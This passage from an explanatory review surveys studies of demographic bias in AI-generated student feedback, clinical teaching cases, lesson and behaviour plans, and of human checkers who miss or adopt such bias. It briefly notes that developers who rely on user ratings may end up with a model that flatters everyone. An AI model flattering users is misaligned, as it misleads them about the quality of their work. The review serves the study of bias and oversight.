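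Even without a student's name and record, the work itself can contain cues about the student. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* compared two sets of maths answers with the same errors but different signs of social class, such as rice from a discount store and organic quinoa from an expensive one. Eight models marked each version 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the wealthier version about 10 points higher and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points higher, while the other six showed no significant gap. Several of those six had given full marks despite the errors, which left no room to score either version higher. The study measured marks rather than comments, and it used only one pair of answer sets, so something other than social class may explain the gaps.

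*Beyond Names* (2026) reports that in languages that mark gender, grammatical forms alone can also bias models' educational recommendations, producing up to 76% of the bias that models showed when prompts included names.

### Measuring the distance between comments

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared whole comments instead of single words. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays that contained gendered words.

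The first experiment swapped the gendered words in the essays, so "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys" became "All she cares about is Seagoing Cowgirls". In the second, the essays stayed the same, but the prompt attributed them to John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school.

Another program, an embedding model, converted each set of comments into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is an arrow pointing in some direction, the distance between two texts is

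distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1.

Even without bias, two sets of comments will differ somewhat. The researchers therefore used a permutation test, which shuffled the comments into two random groups and recalculated the average distance, 5,000 times. If gender made no difference, the real average should fall among the shuffled ones.

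Changing male words to female ones significantly increased the average distance for all six models, by 0.0075 to 0.0107 compared with the shuffled groups. Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect on this measure. When the researchers ran 300 unaltered essays through the models again, the real and shuffled averages differed by at most 0.0003, so random variation between runs can't explain the male-to-female result.

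It is less clear that the result shows bias against female students, because the swapped words mostly described people in the essays, not the students who wrote them. The swaps in each direction also used different essays, so the asymmetry could come from the essays' topics. An essay about "Cowgirls" has a slightly different subject from one about "Cowboys", and comments that repeat the word will differ too.

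In the second experiment, only three of the six models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B) wrote measurably different comments for John and Emily. Besides the name, the prompt mentioned a single-sex school, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the weak effect of names in *Marked Pedagogies*. The distance between the two sets of comments also includes harmless differences, such as opening with "Dear John" rather than "Dear Emily".

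### Why distance is not yet harm

The distance between two pieces of feedback doesn't measure the quality of the advice, so it can't show which student received the better advice. "Add a quotation from the article" and "Support this with the author's own words" give the same advice in different words. "You could add evidence" and "You must add evidence" use nearly the same words, but the first gives the student more choice.

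Du and colleagues read samples of comments by GPT-4o mini and Llama to find out what had changed. They report more controlling language when the student seemed female. For instance, GPT-4o mini's feedback to John described what he "could" do, while its feedback to Emily included the command "Avoid overly complex sentences".

The counts give this conclusion little support. By the researchers' measure, GPT-4o mini used 28.0 expressions that support a student's independence per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. Emily got slightly fewer than John but more than Alex, the student with a neutral name. The samples contained only 50 texts, taken from groups of comments that already differed clearly, so they may exaggerate the typical difference.

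### What personalisation can justify

Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably begin with encouragement or concentrate on grammar. But the teacher decides this case by case, while the models apply the same pattern of feedback to everyone with the same label.

This defence works best for labels that are relevant to how a student learns. Someone whose disability makes reading difficult may benefit from comments in short, plain sentences. That doesn't justify telling her to simplify her own essay, because that advice lowers the standard for her writing. An encouraging tone may help an unmotivated student start revising, but he still needs to hear that his argument lacks structure.

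Extra grammar comments for English learners can help them learn, but they shouldn't replace comments on evidence and reasoning. Low-achieving students may find short corrections easier to act on, but those who haven't met the standard for persuasive writing need help with persuasion at least as much as with spelling.

The defence is weakest for race and sex, because neither indicates what a student's essay needs. Many educators argue that students engage more when teaching acknowledges their culture. That could justify responding to a family story that a student chose to tell, but not bringing up family responsibilities with a Hispanic student who hasn't mentioned any.

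Teachers can personalise comments without using these labels. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) quotes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who gives her AI writing coach a marking scheme and specific goals. She might write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and should aim for four or five, which gives the model something relevant to adapt to.

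### Newer models and the effect on learning

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old, and no one appears to have repeated either feedback study on the leading models of late 2026. The closest newer test is *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), in which five AI tutors, including GPT-5 mini, taught maths, physics and chemistry to a simulated student played by a Llama model. The tutor's prompt stated the student's sex, immigration background, first language or family income. The student's prompt didn't change, so any systematic difference had to start with the tutor.

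Another model scored how well each tutor found mistakes, guided the student and worded corrections. Zhao and colleagues expressed the gap between two groups as a number from −1 to 1, then ignored the sign and averaged the results. They considered a gap of 0.10 large enough to matter. The three largest gaps were all in physics. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had gaps of 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration background, and GPT-5 mini had a gap of 0.21 for first language. Gaps for sex and income were generally smaller.

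Some of these gaps may be partly due to chance, because ignoring the sign of each difference stops random differences in opposite directions from canceling out. If two groups' scores differed on only 50 questions, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.13. Ignoring the sign also hides which group received better teaching. Names produced smaller gaps than stated labels with GPT-5 mini but larger ones with Llama 3.1 8B, so a school can't assume that hiding labels will help equally with every tool.

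Tests on simulated students can't show what real students would learn. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how flattering feedback affects people, though they did not examine differences by race or sex. In their writing study, 198 adults drafted emails, received comments from GPT-5.4 mini and revised their drafts. Participants added an average of 14.7 words when the model was objective and 6.7 when it was gently flattering. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

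This is some evidence against the view that gentle feedback does immediate harm. But the emails were short and fairly easy, and the researchers didn't test whether people later wrote better without help. People in a separate discussion study rated the objective model as less respectful, so a developer who relies on users' ratings may end up with a model that flatters everyone.

AI feedback can help students on average and still be biased. In a trial with 354 undergraduates and 11 teaching assistants, students revised their essays better when the assistants could use and edit AI suggestions than when they wrote all the comments themselves, according to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026). But if AI comments raised most students' essays by six marks and English learners' essays by three, English learners would fall another three marks behind even though every group benefited.

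## Stereotypes in generated teaching materials

When a language model invents many patients with the same disease, it often gives nearly all of them the same sex or race, even when real patients are mixed. Medical students who learn from such cases could form a false idea of who gets the disease. In schools, generated lessons, stories and behaviour plans can change with a child's sex or name, or with how the school is described, though there is less evidence for this. Researchers have mostly measured what the models write, and have rarely tested what students learn from it.

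### A sound case in a misleading set

A clinical vignette is a short description of a patient, often invented, that medical students use to practise diagnosis. A vignette about a Black woman with sarcoidosis is realistic, so a lecturer who checks it will find nothing to correct. But if 93 of the 100 sarcoidosis patients in a question bank are Black, students may conclude that hardly anyone else gets the disease. About two-thirds of American patients with sarcoidosis are not Black, according to figures that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*.

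A series of reasonable choices can produce a false pattern. By the same figures, 52% of Americans with high blood pressure are men, so a man is the best single guess. If a model makes that guess for each of 100 cases, all 100 patients will be men, while a representative set would include 48 women. If each case starts from a fresh prompt, the model has no record of the earlier patients and can't use them to balance the set.

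The same narrowing occurs outside medicine. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared US labour statistics with 1.5 million workers invented by four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, across 41 occupations. The models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic and left Black workers almost entirely out of many occupations. A teacher who asks a model for word problems about people at work could get similarly stereotyped characters.

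Even a small set of generated scenarios can show a clear pattern. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* reports that all 40 patients in its plastic surgery scenarios were female, although the prompts did not specify a gender. If 85% of real patients were women, fewer than one in 600 random samples of 40 patients would be all female.

### Three benchmarks, three verdicts

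Whether a set of cases is skewed depends on what it should look like. Suppose a set of 100 sarcoidosis cases for American students includes 25 Black patients. That is too few if the set should match Americans with sarcoidosis, about 33% of whom are Black, and too many if it should match the US population, which is 13% Black. It is the right number if the set is meant to cover four racial groups equally.

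| Benchmark | Black patients expected | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Real sarcoidosis patients | 33 | −8 | Too few |
| US population | 13 | +12 | Too many |
| Equal shares | 25 | 0 | Correct |

The right benchmark for a set of teaching cases depends on its purpose. Disease rates suit a course that teaches students to judge how likely a diagnosis is. But these rates usually come from diagnosed patients, so if doctors miss a disease in one group, cases that match the rates will repeat the error. Equal shares of each skin tone suit a lesson on recognising a rash across skin tones, as long as students know that the set does not show who gets the disease most often.

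Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, compared 500 simulated UK patients with the 2021 census of England and Wales. GPT-3.5 generated half of the patients and a small version of GPT-4 generated the other half. The small GPT-4 model made 92.8% of its patients male, compared with 49% of the population. None of its patients was under 25 or over 56, and 186 of the 250 were called John. Comparison with the general population makes most sense for a broad mix of patients. Real patients tend to be older than the general population, so comparing the simulated patients with them would probably show an even larger age gap.

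Judging by their names, 74.4% of the patients GPT-3.5 generated were white British, exactly the census share, but none were Black or Asian.

### 36,000 cases from two reasoning models

The largest recent test of vignettes used disease rates. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write cases for 18 conditions, including HIV, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. Each model received ten versions of the prompt 100 times per condition, for a total of 36,000 vignettes. The prompts specified a US population. For each condition, the researchers calculated

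misrepresentation = share of generated patients − share of real patients

If 60% of generated HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the result would be +20 percentage points. The table gives the median across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
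| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The largest distortion was for one condition in which DeepSeek-R1 overstated the share of Black patients by 81 points. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The sex ratio was off by more than 20 points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients, so the medians for women are probably negative because most of the listed conditions are somewhat more common in men.

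Docking and colleagues borrowed their method from a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, which found that 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points, less than either newer model. Because the two studies used different prompts, comparing them can't show that reasoning made the problem worse. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that reasoning helps here, although it reduced bias in Apsel and Jones's word tests.

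In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggested how the distortion might arise. It noted that a disease was "more prevalent in" a group and chose a patient from that group, without using any figures. But a disease can be more common in a group even when most patients are outside it. With the shares above, sarcoidosis is about 3.3 times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else:

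(33/13) / (67/87) ≈ 3.3

### Synthetic records for 20 diseases

Huang, Wu and colleagues found similar distortions in 140,000 synthetic health records, which developers can use to train other software as well as students. Seven open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families each wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases. The table shows how the share of patients from one group changed with the size of the Qwen model, measured in billions of parameters:

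| Patients | Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Real US share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High blood pressure, male | 46.8% | 92.6% | 97.3% | 52.2% |
| Major depression, female | 67.0% | 86.4% | 98.5% | 63.3% |
| Multiple sclerosis, female | 71.7% | 91.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Sarcoidosis, Black | 13.0% | 34.7% | 92.6% | 33.2% |

The researchers conclude that larger models write more complete records but show more bias. However, the trend for sex was not statistically significant, and there were exceptions. In the Llama 2 family, for example, the share of sarcoidosis patients who were Black fell from 88.2% in the smaller model to 53.9% in the larger one. The smallest Qwen model is also a poor benchmark for fairness because more than a third of its records were incomplete.

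Real differences between the sexes can't explain shares close to 100%. Tsintsiper and colleagues found that all four models they tested made every psychiatry patient female, but they point out that women with depression or anxiety outnumber men by only about 1.5 or 2 to 1.

The seven models in the study of synthetic records are now old, but newer ones still get patient demographics wrong, even when asked for realistic proportions. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 to follow real US distributions and avoid stereotypes. Across 5,000 cases, every model's racial mix still differed significantly from the real one for all ten diseases. It may be more reliable to have an ordinary program draw each patient's race and sex from a table of real rates, then ask the model to write a case about that patient.

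### What students might learn from the cases

A medical student who learned about sarcoidosis from cases written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treated them as representative, would believe that the disease is more than 80 times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else. The true figure is about three times. She might not think of sarcoidosis in a white patient with a cough and swollen lymph nodes until other tests had come back negative. In a Black patient with the same symptoms, she might settle on it too early and miss a lymphoma.

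That harm is an inference, and Docking and colleagues call for research on whether biased cases affect clinical decisions. A student's lectures, textbooks and real patients might correct the impression, but other teaching materials might reinforce it, since medical textbooks have their own gaps in who they depict.

Studies of teaching with generated cases have measured outcomes other than whom students expect to have a disease. Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 403 medical students and junior doctors in China to learn from five real surgical cases or five matching ones generated by Gemini 3.0 Pro (*Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*). On a ten-question test straight afterwards, the real-case group averaged 4.95 and the generated-case group 4.61. The difference may have been due to chance, but the trial couldn't rule out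 that generated cases lowered scores by more than half a point, the limit the researchers had set.

Some courses already use generated cases without checking them for bias. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* describes one such course and acknowledges that its researchers did not systematically audit the cases for demographic bias.

### Lesson plans, explanations and stories

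*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) identifies omissions as the main problem in generated civics lessons. In August 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot write 310 lesson plans for the eighth-grade civics standards in Massachusetts. Of the 2,230 activities in the plans, 94% had no multicultural content, which the researchers defined to include civil rights and the experiences of marginalised groups. The plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that followed the war but left out Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells.

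The 94% figure also lacks a clear benchmark. An activity on how a bill becomes law may not need multicultural content, and the researchers did not code teachers' own plans for comparison. Earlier studies they cite found similar gaps in human-made lessons sold online. The omission of the activists is stronger evidence because they are central to the lesson's topic.

How a school is described can also change what a model suggests teaching there. In *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) used ChatGPT-4 to generate 45 eighth-grade lesson plans on probability. Plans for a "successful school" included more mathematical concepts and more advanced technology, while those for a "struggling school" included more monitoring, reinforcement and emotional support. Extra support may be justified, but pupils can't learn concepts that their lessons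 leave out. The study covered only 45 plans on one topic, so the finding needs further testing.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in science and maths explanations for Indian and American students. Four models, including GPT-4o, gave simpler explanations to students from marginalised backgrounds. Family income, language of instruction and disability had the largest effects, and mentioning that the student attended an elite institution did not remove these effects. A simpler explanation can help a struggling student, but a low family income doesn't show that a student is struggling.

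*Once Upon a Bias* (2026), the largest recent study of children's reading material, analysed 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models, with prompts that varied whether the story was for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons put more emphasis on agency, such as taking charge, and less on communion, such as caring for others. These stories were for use at home, and there seem to be no comparable counts for school reading passages and word problems.

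### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

A behaviour plan sets out how staff should respond to a pupil who disrupts lessons or hurts others. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit, tested such plans as part of a risk assessment of four AI teacher assistants: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It concluded that the tools pose moderate risks without proper training and oversight.

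Researchers used Gemini and MagicSchool to generate behaviour plans for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. Half the names in each group were male and half female. The plans for Black-sounding names were more punitive overall, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

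The published examples are milder than that description. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to Annie's aggression and "immediate" ones to Lakeesha's, although an immediate response need not be harsh. Both girls' plans included positive reinforcement, but Kareem's included neither that nor advice on how to respond to his aggression.

In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, says he thought the individual plans for Black-sounding names were "pretty good". He noticed the differences only when he compared the two full sets.

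Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the results, though Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour plans while it investigated. Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If about half of all plans mention de-escalation, a study with 50 plans per group has an 80% chance of detecting a racial gap of about 27 percentage points, such as 64% against 37%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap.

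### From a plan to a pupil's record

A behaviour plan can stay in a pupil's file after the pupil moves to a new teacher. That teacher may read that Lakeesha needs an immediate response to aggression, watch her more closely and record incidents that would have gone unnoticed in Annie's case. Those incidents could then count against Lakeesha when the school decides on a suspension or a class placement.

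Research on human teachers makes it plausible that bias in generated behaviour plans could affect pupils. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which teachers expected less of poorer and minority pupils than of others with the same performance, and these expectations affected the teachers' recommendations and the pupils' long-term outcomes. The evidence on generated behaviour plans covers only their wording. The test used hypothetical pupils, so Torney's warning of "really large impacts" on pupils is a prediction.

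Common Sense Media advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans, progress reports or the individual education plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities. Bias is one reason, and another is that these documents draw on months of observation that a short prompt can't contain. MagicSchool tells users to leave out pupils' names, which removes one cue but leaves any slant in the teacher's description of the child.

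## Why people who check the text miss the bias

In experiments, people who check machine output often leave in plainly visible errors, and some adopt the machine's slant. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, partly explains this. But even a careful and sceptical reader can miss a bias that shows only when someone compares texts.

These findings matter because many safeguards depend on the person who checks the text, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out that current laws don't define what adequate supervision is. For a checker to keep bias out of the final text, four things have to go right:

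| What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| She reads the draft closely | She skims it or sends it as it is |
| She recognises the bias | She has nothing to compare the draft with |
| She corrects what she recognises | She notices a problem but defers to the machine |
| Her own judgement stays independent | She takes on the machine's slant |

Skimming the text and deferring to the machine are both forms of automation bias. Having nothing to compare the text with is a different problem, because more effort or confidence would not solve it. A checker who has adopted the machine's slant may keep reproducing it after she stops using the machine.

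### Doctors who sent flawed replies

Many health systems now use a model to draft replies to patients' online messages. To test how closely doctors read such drafts, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to check 18 drafts, four of which had serious flaws. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the flaws: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency dismissed as a stomach bug.

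PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch four flaws in AI-generated drafts. On average, each physician missed about two-thirds of the flaws, and only one fixed all four. Each flaw was missed by at least 13 physicians, and between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts. The researchers suspect that the physicians were less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

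Skimming can't explain every missed flaw. If at least 65% of the physicians missed a flaw and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, at least 20% edited the draft but left the flaw in.

Clinicians may be more selective at work than in a simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies a model drafted. But this is weak evidence that they read the drafts closely, because the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

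Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules about which emissions to count. Each rate comes from only a few tables. Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain the misses, since people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly.

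People also rejected fewer figures, and let more errors through, when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. They rejected fewer correct figures too, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft has a similar incentive to accept it, because signing it is quicker than writing a sentence to restore a missing symptom. People who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

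### Choosing between equal candidates

A hiring experiment shows how people can follow a biased AI's recommendations without making an obvious mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people read job applications and chose three of five candidates to interview. The researchers matched the work histories of white and non-white candidates for quality, and signalled race through names and memberships in groups such as an Asian student union. They also invented the AI's recommendations to control which race they favoured and how strongly.

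People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched or contradicted common racial stereotypes, so people's own stereotypes can't be the main explanation.

When two candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them, and neither choice is wrong. The discrimination appears only across many choices. Similarly, if a generated summary is one of several that a competent colleague might have written, a social worker can reasonably accept it, and any bias would appear only across many summaries.

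The people in the hiring experiment had more evidence of bias than she does. When the AI was most biased, it recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other, and participants saw all the candidates on the same screen. The results therefore also reflect deference to the AI. Under some conditions, its recommendations influenced even people who thought them poor or unimportant.

No one appears to have tested how often clinicians or teachers notice a bias that is visible only when many generated texts are compared. The closest evidence is Robbie Torney's remark that he noticed the differences between pupils' behaviour plans only when he compared the full sets.

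### Teachers who left a harsh grade too low

Checkers may also leave an error in even when they have the information to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a pupil's exercise and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The screen showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the 5, and others that an AI system had.

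Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers calculated

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either version. The average gaps were:

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Gap if from a colleague | Gap if from an AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences such as teachers' subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by about 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade.

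Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. When teachers thought a colleague had suggested the harsh grade, their grades were still 1.4 points off on average.

The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, science and maths teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, and those less confident with technology. The margins of error for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are tentative.

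In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one, and the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a grade. The experiment also can't show what each teacher noticed, and some may have looked less carefully at a grade from an AI. But the marked answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so deference is the more likely explanation.

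Deference is easier to identify when people commit to an answer first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of cases where it agreed. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a second opinion can help with a hard judgement, but the AI's opinion was biased.

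Experts sometimes trust machines too little. For example, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions. But a radiologist can compare the prediction with her own reading of the scan, while someone who reads only a summary has no independent view of the record.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from a machine's errors either. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors judged a treatment to be moderately effective even though patients healed just as often without it. Their results were close to those of lay people in an earlier study.

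### Writing that changes the writer's mind

People can also adopt a machine's bias while writing with it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people and published the study in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. For some of them, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of testing as they typed. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. The suggestions shifted opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

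In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted their opinions towards the slant, while the control group did not. Most people who saw the suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the tool had influenced them.

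The researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided, so an accidental slant might have less effect. They also measured only short-term changes. Still, a reviewer who uses a slanted tool to polish a report may come to agree with the slant and therefore see no reason to correct it.

Generated text can also change how people judge men and women. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations that GPT-3.5 explained in brief character descriptions. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions fitted gender stereotypes and less stereotyped when the descriptions contradicted them.

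Checkers also bring slants of their own, like the clinicians in Irvine who added "refused" to AI drafts more often than they removed it.

### Why warnings helped in one task and not another

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the slant before they wrote and told others afterwards. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute's study, but the task was very different.

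They asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and in the other version the rule was reversed. An AI gave advice on 60 samples, ten of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours, and its advice on those ten was always wrong. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong:

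| Experiment | Information about the AI | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions. It also gives the clearest support for warnings, because people who had read that AI can be biased and make mistakes misclassified significantly fewer samples. In the first experiment, telling people that 20% of the advice was wrong significantly reduced errors compared with telling them nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Telling them that 20% was wrong was not significantly better than telling them that 80% was correct.

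In the third experiment, while the AI was on, people who used it made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone, whether or not they had read the warning. After the AI was turned off, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people carried over into their own decisions. What weakens that conclusion is that the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

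Each tissue sample with a 60:40 mix has a right answer, which a warned person can find by looking at the cells. A person writing about the death penalty can't check her opinion in the same way. She may know that the suggestions are slanted, but she doesn't know what she would have thought without them. Writing may also change opinions in ways that a warning doesn't prevent. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their views from what they have written, or that the tool's arguments may come to mind more easily.

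People may discount a bias more easily when the machine is openly arguing for something. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested how well ChatGPT could persuade people to adopt economists' consensus view in short conversations about misconceptions in economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

A doctor who has just seen the patient can act on a warning that AI notes may be biased, because they can check the note against what they remember of the visit. The same warning is less useful to a specialist who reads the note a month later, since it doesn't tell them what this note left out.

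### How much bias a checker would remove

Checkers catch some errors, but the results may still be unequal. Suppose again that a model omits a need for help with washing from 18% of women's summaries and 12% of men's. If checkers restored one omission in three, about the rate at which the physicians fixed flawed drafts, the omission rates would fall to 12% and 8%. More summaries would be accurate, and the gap would shrink from six percentage points to four. But a woman's summary would still be 1.5 times as likely as a man's to omit the need.

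Checkers who restored omissions equally well for both sexes would still leave a gap unless they caught every omission. Removing what remained would require fixing the model. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the hiring experiment, argues that developers must reduce their systems' biases and that policy is needed too. "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI," she says in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

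The experiments may also understate how much subtle bias gets past checkers. The Greek teachers could see which answers were correct, and the physicians could compare each draft with the patient's message and their own medical knowledge. Goulas and colleagues reason that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to catch subtler flaws. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of conceptual errors, which fits that view. This is still an inference, because none of these experiments measured how often checkers correct omissions that are more common for one group than another. Clinicians who know their patients might correct more of those omissions than the simulations suggest.

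## Counterfactual testing and why its results conflict

Counterfactual tests of language models have produced conflicting results. A large audit published in 2025 found that models changed their advice about emergency patients when told the patients' race, income or sexuality. Another, from November 2026, found no reliable sign that models treat pain differently by race or sex. Both findings can be right, because the result depends on the cases, the cue, the kind of answer and the number of comparisons. Chance also affects the results, since a model often changes its answer even when the prompt stays the same.

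### Counterfactual fairness, from numbers to text

Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness in 2017, for systems that predict a number or a category. A prediction is fair to a person if

P(Ŷ_(A←a)(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_(A←b)(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group b. Here A is the person's group, which is actually a, and X is everything else on record about them, with the values x. U stands for background factors that the group doesn't affect. Ŷ is the prediction, and A←b means setting the group to b and letting everything that depends on the group change too. The left side is the probability of prediction y for the person as they are. The right side is its probability if the same person had belonged to group b.

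Nobody can observe the right side for a real patient, so tests use a simpler condition. Lee and colleagues wrote it for emergency triage as

f(c, d_1) = f(c, d_2)

where f is the model, c is the clinical information, and d_1 and d_2 are two descriptions of the patient's sex and race. The model should give both versions the same urgency.

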